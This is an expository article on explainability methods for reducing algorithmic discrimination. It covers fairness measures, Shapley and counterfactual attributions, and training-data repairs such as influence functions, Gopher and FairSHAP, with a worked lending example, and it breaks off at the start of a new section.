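# Explainability calculations before, during and after training as a means of reducing algorithmic discrimination

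## Bias, fairness measures and explanation calculations

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system unjustifiably treats a group of people who share a protected attribute worse than others. A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, on the basis of which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. The system is usually a statistical model trained on past records to score loan applicants, rank job seekers or estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Discrimination is direct if the system treats people worse because of the protected attribute, and indirect if a neutral rule puts the group at an unjustified disadvantage.

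Explainability calculations are statistical procedures that show which training records, inputs or internal features drive a model's output. Developers can run them on the training data, build them into training, or run them on the finished model. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wrote that interpretability helps ensure impartial decisions because it lets developers detect and correct bias in the training data. *Beyond XAI* (2023) found that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. If an explanation shows that a lending model relies on race, the lender can remove race from the model. The effect on loan decisions is harder to determine, because an explanation can change while every decision stays the same.

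### How a model comes to discriminate

A model that learns by example treats its examples as correct. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), presented at a meeting of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes how this affects hiring. If an employer has for years rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model fitted to its records will associate those degrees with rejection. Performance reviews that marked disabled workers down for equal work have the same effect, and nothing in the data shows that the labels are wrong. Even accurate records can be the wrong label for what a model is meant to predict. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (Chomiak and Miktus, 2021) recounts how American hospitals used past health spending as a measure of health, although Black and white patients had unequal access to care.

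Skewed samples can also bias a model. If few older employees appear in the records of people who excelled, and those few have unusual credentials, the model learns to give more weight to the credentials of the younger majority. Skewed samples often lead to higher error rates for some groups than for others. A 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, which Chomiak and Miktus cite, found that widely used facial analysis systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The training sets contained too few darker-skinned women. Coarse inputs can also make errors unequal. An employer who judges applicants by the reputation of their college will overlook capable people who went elsewhere, and if members of a protected group attend the famous colleges at lower rates, the employer will overlook capable members of that group more often.

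Proxies are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses the word only for inputs whose use can lead to indirect discrimination, and gives the example of Griggs v. Duke Power, a US case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for jobs where it had little relevance. Proxies are harder to deal with when they are also useful predictors. Evolv, a company that sold software for estimating staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It dropped the input because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept using it.

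Barocas and Selbst divide these problems into models that are not good enough and models that are too good. Better labels and fuller samples can help with the first kind. They help much less with the second, where a proxy accurately reflects an unequal world. People most want an explanation of what the model is doing in this second case.

### Fairness measures and their conflict

An outcome gap is a difference between groups in a model's decisions, scores or error rates. People disagree about which gap matters. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the definitions that most later work uses. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 if the applicant gets the loan).

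Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, which makes false positive rates equal as well:

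$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Hardt and colleagues objected to statistical parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Statistical parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, a lender that approves exactly those people meets equalized odds but misses statistical parity by 20 percentage points. Whether the lender or the measure is at fault depends on why the repayment rates differ.

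The share of a group with the outcome in question is its base rate, and once base rates differ, other pairs of measures collide too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with one line of algebra. Write $p$ for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value (the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

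$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Her data came from COMPAS, a risk score used on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. PPV must be equal for a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. If the false negative rates are also equal, the formula makes the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, and retraining cannot change that. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required that a score of 0.3, for example, mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and that people without it do too. All three conditions can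 hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if the data come close to one of those cases. A claim that a method reduced discrimination is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

All the measures above are also limited because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, and ignore the inputs and the form of the model. Hardt and colleagues stated this limitation of their own measures. Two situations that most people would judge differently can therefore produce identical statistics. For example, an input may cause repayment in one situation and merely accompany group membership in the other. This is probably the best argument for explanation calculations in this field, because they take the inputs and the model into account.

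### Attributions and counterfactuals

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable system as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. Much of the work on fairness uses a narrower kind of explanation that assigns a number to each input. This number, called an attribution, measures how much the input contributed to one output, relative to a baseline.

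The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a family of methods for explaining model outputs. Let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect from the model on knowing only the inputs in the set $S$. Now reveal all $n$ inputs one at a time in some order $\pi$, and write $B_i(\pi)$ for the set of inputs that come before input $i$. The attribution of input $i$ is

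$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(B_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when input $i$ joins the inputs before it. This change can depend on the order in which inputs are added when they interact or overlap, so the formula sums it over all $n!$ possible orders and divides by $n!$ to get an average. The baseline is the expected score with no inputs known, which is the population average. The attributions plus the baseline add up exactly to the person's score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

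Integrated gradients suit neural networks, whose outputs have a slope with respect to every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a chosen baseline $x'$, such as a black image, walk in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up the slope along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

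Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both produce attributions that sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and both give zero to any input the function does not depend on, but they can still disagree. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

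A counterfactual explanation drops the idea of shares and describes a small change to a person's inputs that would change the decision. The example in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have brought the loan. To find such a change for a person $x$ and a desired score $y'$, they solve

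$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term pulls the score towards the target, and $d$ keeps the altered person close to the real one. Their preferred distance divides each change by the typical spread of that input, and using it tends to change only a few inputs at a time. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes a group version called burden, the average distance members of a group would have to move to reach a favourable decision.

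Wachter and colleagues made only modest claims about what counterfactual explanations could do for fairness. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The closest counterfactuals that gave black students an average predicted score changed their race to white as well as their exam result, which is evidence that the model's treatment of them depended on race. For white students, the same model's counterfactuals did not change race, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistics were likely to be the best tools for finding systematic bias, and that explanations of single decisions were a poor substitute.

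### A lender's scoring rule

A small invented case shows how these quantities relate. A lender scores applicants by the rule

$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.5J + 0.1Z$$

where $J$ is 1 for an applicant with a stable job and $Z$ is 1 for an applicant who lives in a favoured postcode. Sex is not an input.

| | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job (weight 0.5) | 80% | 40% | 0.20 |
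| Favoured postcode (weight 0.1) | 80% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Mean score | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

If the inputs are treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula for an additive rule like this one reduces to each input's weight times its difference from its average. With equal numbers of men and women among the applicants, the average score is 0.555. A woman with no stable job and an address elsewhere gets −0.30 for the job and −0.055 for the postcode, which brings her from 0.555 to her score of 0.20. Integrated gradients from the same baseline give the same numbers. Sex gets an attribution of zero for every applicant because the rule does not use it, yet the mean scores of men and women differ by 0.25.

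Comparing attributions between groups is therefore more useful than looking for the protected attribute in the list of attributions, which would clear this lender. The average attribution of the job is +0.10 for men and −0.10 for women, and that of the postcode is +0.025 and −0.025. The differences, or attribution disparities, are 0.20 and 0.05, which together account for the whole gap. A different baseline would shift every individual's attributions but not the disparities. Models with interacting inputs need more elaborate ways of dividing up the gap. The zero attribution for sex depends on the assumption that inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee's full definition uses the expected score given a known fact about the applicant, and learning that the applicant is a woman lowers this expectation from 0.555 to 0.43. Under that definition, sex can receive a nonzero attribution even though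 the formula does not use it.

If the lender responds to the explanation by removing the postcode, the obvious proxy, the postcode's attribution disparity vanishes and the gap in mean scores shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, removing the postcode changes no decisions. With or without it, applicants with a stable job pass and the rest fail, so 80% of men and 40% of women get loans. Counterfactuals would not reveal the problem either, because every refused applicant needs the same single change, a stable job, which makes the burden equal among refused men and women.

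The lender could instead add 0.25 to every woman's score. That closes the gap in mean scores, but it raises the attribution for sex from zero to a large value. Whether the lender may do this is a legal question. Whether it should depends partly on whether a stable job predicts repayment well enough to justify the 0.20 that comes from it, which attributions cannot settle. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes a tension between two theories of discrimination law: anticlassification, which objects to sorting people by protected attributes, and antisubordination, which objects to keeping a group in an inferior position. An attribution of zero for sex would satisfy the anticlassification view, but it does not help the women without loans.

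### Before, during and after training

The division into three stages comes from work on repairing models. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) organised IBM's open-source fairness toolkit around pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting records or swapping some labels close to the decision boundary. In-processing changes how the model learns, often by adding a penalty for dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. Post-processing adjusts the model's output without retraining it, as Hardt and colleagues did by setting different score thresholds for different groups.

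Explanation methods have a parallel division. Chomiak and Miktus present the two divisions together, placing study of the data before modelling, interpretable models (simple enough that a person can read the whole rule) during it, and methods such as attributions and counterfactuals after it. The parallel is useful, but a developer may run a calculation at one stage and make the repair at another. For example, an influence function estimates how a trained model would change if developers removed certain training examples. It needs a trained model, but the repair it suggests is to the data.

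Detecting bias and removing it are also separate tasks. The first release of AI Fairness 360 had more than 71 measures for detecting bias and 9 algorithms for mitigating it, in separate parts of the software. Fragkathoulas and colleagues distinguish between explanations that help measure unfairness, those that help people understand its causes, and those that help in designing a remedy. An attribution disparity can show exactly where a gap comes from, as it does for the lender, without showing which intervention would close the gap or what trade-offs it would involve.

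### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

The fullest account of what researchers expect from explanations is by Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They searched for papers from 2016 onwards, narrowed 1,003 records to 122 and followed citations from there until they had 175 articles. Then they extracted the claims about fairness and grouped them into seven types:

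1. Explanations help to achieve fairness in some general sense.
2. They enable people to report on whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion, usually by checking its use of protected attributes.
3. They enable people to trace unfairness to particular records or inputs.
4. They enable people to mitigate unfairness, for instance by dropping inputs or penalising attributions during training.
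5. They inform people's own judgement of whether a system is fair.
6. They improve people's perception of a system's fairness.
7. They enable people to put their own ideas of fairness into practice, for instance by overruling the model or adjusting its inputs.

The general claim is too vague to test, and Deck and colleagues quickly dismiss it. Decision rates alone can show that a model meets a fairness criterion, without any explanation, and a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair. The claims about reporting, tracing and mitigating are specific enough to test, but a recurring objection to them is that low importance of a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness between groups. Proxies can carry the same information, as in the lender's rule, and where base rates differ, statistical parity may require the model to use the attribute. Methods that erase differences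 between groups can even make a model less fair. If richer students can pay for coaching and retake an entrance test, the same score may mean different things for students from different groups, and a model that ignores group will favour the pattern that holds for the majority.

Deck and colleagues also object that many papers never say why using a protected attribute is wrong in the case at hand. Drawing on the philosopher Reuben Binns, they argue that treating a model as fair because it doesn't use the attribute assumes that differences between groups stem from personal choices and not from structural injustice. This objection is more to the papers' reasoning than to their calculations, but it does affect what a low attribution can prove. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that methods which explain a finished model from its inputs and outputs alone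 cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. The survey also argues that explanations can themselves be unfair, independently of the predictions they explain.

Claims about how explanations affect people need evidence from human participants, which few papers provide. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) included any evaluation with human participants. One study in Deck and colleagues' survey found that perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the decision was favourable, and that people tended to regard unfavourable decisions as unfair whatever the explanation. It is also unclear why explanations should improve perceptions of a system that is unfair, and Deck and colleagues would prefer perceptions to match the system's actual fairness.

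## Calculations on the training data

Some calculations need only a table of past decisions, so a developer can run them before training a model. They can split the gap in decisions between two groups into parts and find inputs that carry information about the protected attribute. Other calculations trace a gap to particular training records. Researchers usually class these as pre-processing, although the developer must first train a model, then run the calculation, change the data and train again.

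### Explained and unexplained gaps

Two groups can have different average outcomes because their members differ in relevant ways, or because comparable members fare differently. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these two parts of the difference. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published similar methods in 1973, and Oaxaca used his to study the wage gap between men and women.

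*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) presents a version for machine learning. Earlier repair methods had treated the whole difference in approval rates as discrimination. The paper cites a counterexample from the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in 1973. Within departments there was a small bias in favour of women, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

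Their method starts from an explanatory input $e$, such as the department. For each value of $e$, it takes the average of the men's and women's approval rates as the rate that both should have had, written $P^*(+\mid e)$. The explained gap is the difference that would remain if everyone faced those rates:

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{e}\big[P(e\mid \text{men}) - P(e\mid \text{women})\big]\,P^*(+\mid e)$$

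The rest of the gap is unexplained. Suppose the lender from the previous section wants to train a model on decisions that its staff made in the past, for equal numbers of men and women:

| | Men | Women | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a stable job | 80% | 40% | |
| Approved, with a stable job | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Approved, without one | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Approved overall | 65% | 35% | |

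The gap is 30 percentage points. Differences in job status explain (0.80 − 0.40) × 70 + (0.20 − 0.60) × 20 = 20 points of it. The other 10 points are the difference between men and women with the same job status.

The split depends on which approval rates serve as the standard. In the table, a stable job raises approval by 50 points for both sexes, so the men's rates, the women's rates and the average all produce the same split. If staff had approved only 55% of women with stable jobs, the gap would be 34 points, and jobs would explain 20 of them by the men's rates, 16 by the women's and 18 by the average. The standard could also be the actual approval rate of everyone with a given job status, which is 71.7% with a stable job and 17.5% without. That would raise the explained part in the table from 20 to 21.7 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected this option because past bias against women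 lowers the approval rate of any category in which women are common, making the category look more selective than it is.

A difference can be explained without being justified. The 20 points reflect that more men than women had stable jobs and that staff favoured people who had them. Approval records cannot show whether staff were right to do so, because they contain no information about repayment. Women may also have fewer stable jobs because employers discriminated against them. The choice of explanatory input matters too. In Adult, a benchmark dataset of US census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000, the input "relationship" explains much of the gap between men and women, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife". Žliobaitė and colleagues concluded that the law or experts in the field must choose the explanatory inputs. The longer version of their work, Kamiran,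 Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, treats a difference that education explains as neither undesirable nor illegal. That conclusion needs a separate argument about education, which the arithmetic does not provide.

The unexplained part doesn't prove discrimination either, because the lender's 10 points could come from something missing from the table, such as the size of the loans people asked for. *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* (Zhang, Wu and Wu) objects that existing methods could not separate the influence of discrimination from other influences correlated with it. It uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, to measure the effect of the protected attribute along particular paths. This separates the influences only if the graph is correct.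 Any error in the recorded outcome also affects both the explained and unexplained parts, as when hospitals recorded spending in place of medical need.

A developer can use the split to repair the data. Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed "local massaging", which changes labels within each category until men and women have the same approval rate. It needs a simple model to rank the applicants so that it can change borderline cases first, on the theory that bias most often affects close decisions. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender would change 50 men's labels from approval to refusal and 50 women's labels from refusal to approval. Men's approval rate would fall to 60% and women's would rise to 40%, leaving the explained gap of 20 points.

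The Adult data show why the choice of target matters. When Žliobaitė and colleagues trained a decision tree without sex as an input, much of the unexplained gap remained. When they changed labels to give men and women equal overall rates, the total gap vanished, but women then had an advantage over men of the same marital status. That counts as reverse discrimination only if marital status is a legitimate reason for the gap, which is doubtful when predicting income.

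### Finding proxies

Deleting the protected attribute from a table does not delete the information about it. Chomiak and Miktus describe a measure of what is left, which Kamishima and colleagues proposed in 2011 under the name latent prejudice. It is the mutual information between the other inputs $x$ and the protected attribute $a$:

$$\mathrm{LP} = \sum_{x,a}\Pr(x,a)\,\log\frac{\Pr(x,a)}{\Pr(x)\Pr(a)}$$

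It equals zero if the inputs contain no information about the attribute. A more direct check is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs and measure its accuracy on held-out records.

Half of the lender's applicants are men and half are women, so guessing an applicant's sex by coin toss would be correct 50% of the time. Guessing from job status alone would be correct 70% of the time, and from postcode alone 75%. Job status provides 0.12 bits of information about sex and postcode provides 0.19, where 1 bit would reveal sex completely. If the two inputs are independent within each sex, using both gives 76% accuracy, so removing the postcode would only lower accuracy to 70%.

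The postcode is the stronger proxy by this test, but in the lender's scoring rule it accounted for 0.05 of the gap in mean scores, while the job accounted for 0.20. A proxy affects the outcome gap only to the extent that the model uses it. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore calculated how much information each input carries about sex and about the label. An input that carries a lot of information about both is hard to handle, because removing it would narrow the gap but also make predictions worse.

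A model trained on biased decisions can also use a proxy in a way the original decision-makers did not. In the lender's records, a stable job raises anyone's chance of approval by 50 points and being a man raises it by 10. If the lender deletes sex and fits a model to job status alone, the model learns the pooled approval rates of 71.7% for applicants with a stable job and 17.5% for those without. A stable job now adds 54 points instead of 50 because it also stands in for sex. The gap in predicted approval between men and women is 21.7 points, so deleting sex removed most, but not all, of the unexplained 10 points. A postcode that staff had ignored would also gain weight if the lender included it in the model.

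Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination and define it as a change in the causal influence of inputs associated with the protected attribute. An earlier version, *Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning*, used SHAP attributions and average treatment effects to show that leading methods for fair learning can cause induced discrimination, on synthetic and real data. The lender could avoid it by fitting the model with sex included, so that the job keeps its effect of 50 points, and then averaging over sex when it makes predictions. The gap would then be the explained 20 points, but the lender would have to collect data on sex, the attribute it wants to ignore.

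Developers can also alter the proxies. Chomiak and Miktus describe a method by Feldman and colleagues that shifts the values of each input until they have the same distribution in both groups. It handles inputs one at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal the group. It also tends to lower accuracy, but a developer can limit the loss by shifting the values only partway.

### Influence functions

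A developer whose model has a large gap may want to know which training records caused it. The direct way to find out is to delete a record, retrain the model and measure the gap again. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that doing this for every record usually takes too much computation. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate how the gap would change without retraining the model.

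Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ records. At that point the slope of the average loss is zero. Now give one record $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The parameters must move by some $\Delta$ until the slope is zero again, and for small $\epsilon$ this means

$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*) \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

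Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the record's loss rises fastest, so extra weight on the record pulls the parameters the opposite way. The matrix of second derivatives, $H$, measures how strongly the data as a whole resist that pull. Deleting the record corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. If $F$ is a fairness measure such as the statistical parity gap, deletion changes it by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

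The parts of this formula that take the most computation are the same for every record, so a developer can calculate them once and then score the whole dataset quickly.

### Gopher

A list of influential records is hard to interpret. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher that looks for describable groups of records, such as "women aged 45 or over". They define the causal responsibility of a set of training records $S$ as the share of the bias that disappears after retraining without it:

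$$R(S) = \frac{F(\theta) - F(\theta_{\bar S})}{F(\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta_{\bar S}$ is the model trained without $S$, and $F$ is the gap on a test set. If removing a set of loan records cut the gap from 30 points to 18, the set's responsibility would be 0.4. A negative value means that removing the set widens the gap.

Gopher uses influence functions to estimate responsibility. Adding up the influences of single records treats each deletion as if the others had not happened, so Gopher adds a second-order term for the way similar records reinforce one another. It then searches over patterns:

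1. It lists every single condition, such as "age 45 or over", and discards those that cover less than a set share of the data, 5% in the main experiments.
2. It joins patterns that differ in one condition, and keeps the longer pattern only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both shorter ones.
3. It ranks the patterns by responsibility divided by the share of the data covered, and skips any that overlap too much with a pattern already chosen.

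The statistical parity gap fell most on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers on which the model favoured older people. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data, reduced the gap by 55.2%. On records of police stops in New York, removing the top pattern, which covered 16.9% of the data, reduced the gap by 25.6%.

Pradhan and colleagues connect the bias in the Adult dataset to a known flaw in the data. The income column reports household income for married people, and the dataset contains more married men than married women. A model trained on it learns to associate being a married man with high income, partly because the column counts his wife's earnings as his. This kind of finding is especially useful because someone could correct the error at the source.

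However, that finding was not among Gopher's top results, because the ranking divides the reduction in bias by the share of records a pattern covers. The condition "married" covers about 47% of the records, and removing them almost eliminates the bias. The three patterns that Gopher listed for a neural network each covered 6% to 8% of the data and reduced the gap by 6% to 12%. One of them was divorced or separated women aged 45 or over. An analyst would still need to know how the census recorded income to identify the flaw from these patterns.

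High responsibility is also weak evidence that a group's records are wrong. The older customers in the German patterns mostly had good credit labels, and deleting records with good labels from the favoured group will narrow a gap whether or not those labels were correct. Pradhan and colleagues described such groups as possible errors that need attention. They got more direct evidence by planting harmful records in a dataset. A standard outlier detector found none of these records, while the two clusters with the highest estimated influence contained almost 70% of them.

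On neural networks, the method's influence estimates fell far below the effects that Pradhan and colleagues measured by retraining. Influence functions also need a smooth loss, which rules out models built from decision trees. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) searches for similar patterns in random forests with machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing a record's effect from a trained model without retraining from scratch. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses a modified influence function to find the records behind a neural network's bias, then removes their effect from the network directly.

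### FairSHAP

Gopher selects records, whereas FairSHAP selects single values within them. Zhu, Bian and You (2025), in *FairSHAP*, a paper for the 2026 AISTATS conference, start from a quantity called discriminative risk, the change in a person's prediction when only the protected attribute changes:

$$\mathrm{DR}(x) = \big|f(\check{x}, A=0) - f(\check{x}, A=1)\big|$$

Here $\check{x}$ stands for all the other inputs. The procedure has five steps:

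1. Train a first model on the original data.
2. Match each person in one group with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
3. Build hybrid records that take some values from the person and the rest from the match, and calculate the discriminative risk of each hybrid. The Shapley value of an input is then its average contribution to the person's discriminative risk, compared with the match.
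4. Wherever an input's Shapley value is 0.05 or more, replace the person's value with the match's value.
5. Repeat with the groups swapped, combine the edited records and train a new model on them.

If a woman's part-time hours make the model's prediction for her depend heavily on her sex, FairSHAP replaces the hours in her record with those of a similar man. Her recorded sex never changes, because discriminative risk already compares both values of sex, so the Shapley value of sex is zero. Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.05 after finding stable results between 0.03 and 0.07.

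Zhu and colleagues prove that under the first model each replacement lowers the person's discriminative risk by at least 0.05, apart from an error due to interactions between inputs. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between the person and the match. On Adult, the average distance was 1.56 for matches and 3.98 for random pairs. But changing one category moves a record by about 1.41 under the coding used, so the proof alone does not show that the error is negligible for these matches. The proof also does not apply to the retrained model, which is a different function.

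A second theorem shows that the outcome gap, measured as the difference in mean scores, is at most the average discriminative risk plus the total variation distance between the two groups' other inputs. That distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Lowering discriminative risk lowers this upper bound but does not necessarily reduce the gap. For example, the lender's scoring rule from the previous section does not use sex, so discriminative risk is zero for every applicant and FairSHAP would edit nothing, yet men's mean score is 0.25 higher. If job and postcode are independent within each sex, the total variation distance is 0.52, so the bound is well above the actual gap. FairSHAP acts on a model's direct use of the protected attribute and on the inputs that amplify it, so it cannot remove a gap that comes entirely through proxies.

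### Results on held-out people

Zhu and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on five datasets and measured the results on held-out records, averaging over five splits of the data. The table gives percentages before and after FairSHAP:

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Training values edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 66.50 → 66.30 | 5.12 → 3.01 | 12.87 → 11.26 | 1.56 |
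| COMPAS, sex | 66.98 → 66.09 | 15.48 → 13.26 | 12.43 → 9.85 | 1.13 |
| COMPAS, race | 66.89 → 66.27 | 14.36 → 13.44 | 14.38 → 15.68 | 1.26 |
| Adult, sex | 87.22 → 86.92 | 18.05 → 15.58 | 7.35 → 3.93 | 0.12 |
| Adult, race | 87.21 → 87.20 | 10.34 → 8.51 | 8.08 → 2.87 | 0.14 |
| Census Income, sex | 93.77 → 93.81 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Default Credit, sex | 81.41 → 81.45 | 3.35 → 3.06 | 3.48 → 2.16 | 0.04 |

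The statistical parity gap fell in all seven rows, and accuracy never fell by a full percentage point. The reductions were mostly small, though, and the results varied considerably between splits. On German Credit, the gap after editing was 3.01 points with a standard deviation of 3.47. The clearest improvement was on Adult for sex, where the gap fell by 2.47 points, with standard deviations of 0.66 before editing and 1.30 after. Zhu and colleagues write that accuracy improved on COMPAS, but it fell for both attributes in their reported figures. The equal opportunity gap grew on COMPAS for race, and the gap in positive predictive value grew in some cases, from 13.4 to 18.5 points on German Credit and from 2.8 to 4.7 on Adult for sex.

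Using Shapley values to choose the edits does seem to help. When Zhu and colleagues copied the same number of values from the match on Adult but chose them at random, the statistical parity gap stayed at 18.2 points, compared with 15.6 for FairSHAP. They found a smaller difference on the other large datasets, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating Shapley values for many inputs.

The same experiments tested three older methods. Deleting race from COMPAS widened the statistical parity gap from 14.4 to 20.7 points, whereas deleting sex narrowed the gap between men and women from 15.5 to 10.8. Feldman and colleagues' method reduced the racial gap on Adult to 7.0 points, further than FairSHAP did, but accuracy fell from 87.2% to 83.2%. A method that removes linear correlation with the protected attribute reduced discriminative risk for sex on Adult to zero, but the statistical parity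 gap was still 18.2 points.

The correlation method achieved a perfect score on discriminative risk, the measure that FairSHAP tries to reduce, but did not change the outcome gap. On the same data, FairSHAP reduced discriminative risk by only 13% and narrowed the gap by 14%. Discriminative risk is therefore a poor measure of the outcome gap, and a developer who uses it to choose edits still has to measure the gap separately.

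Gopher's larger reductions warrant more caution. Pradhan and colleagues confirmed them by retraining and measuring the gap on test records outside the training data. But causal responsibility is defined using the gap on those same records, so the search picked the patterns that worked best for those particular people. The reductions could be smaller for new applicants, and checking this would require a third set of records. Gopher also does not optimise for accuracy, and instead prefers small patterns as a substitute.

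### Do edited records still describe anyone?

The records that remain after deletion describe real people, but some groups are missing. Removing older women from the German Credit dataset narrows the age gap by giving the model less evidence about them, even though they will still apply for loans.

Gopher can also edit training records instead of deleting them, by searching for one change to apply to everyone in a pattern. In German Credit, it changed the records of women aged 45 or over to those of men under 45, which reduced the gap by 42.0%, less than deleting them did. In Adult, it changed the marital status of a group of divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over to married, which reduced the gap by 13.8%, slightly more than deletion did. These edits help show what the model has learned, but they do not correct any mistake in the data about these people.

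FairSHAP's edits are rarer and take their values from a real person with the same label. Zhu and colleagues measure data fidelity by the distance between the original and edited distributions, which is bound to be small when the edits change about one value in a thousand. This distance does not measure whether the values within a record are consistent. Because FairSHAP edits columns separately and never changes sex, it could copy "husband" into the record of a woman. The datasets also use a separate yes-or-no column for each category, so an edit could leave someone listed as both married and divorced. A tree model will train on such records without difficulty, but they would mislead an auditor who later reads the training data.

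Reweighting avoids this problem because it leaves every record unchanged. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate how removing each training record would change the model's loss on each group. The simpler of its two variants gives the same reduced weight, between 0 and 1, to every record whose removal would lower the loss for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged group. The other variant sets a separate weight for each record and limits the drop in predictive performance. Yang and colleagues tested both variants with logistic regression on seven datasets, using four fairness measures. Across the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, the first variant reduced the gap between groups by more than half in 17 and the second in 19. One of the measures, which they call equality of opportunity, compares false positive rates, whereas Hardt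 and colleagues' equal opportunity compares true positive rates.

### Questions about one person's decision

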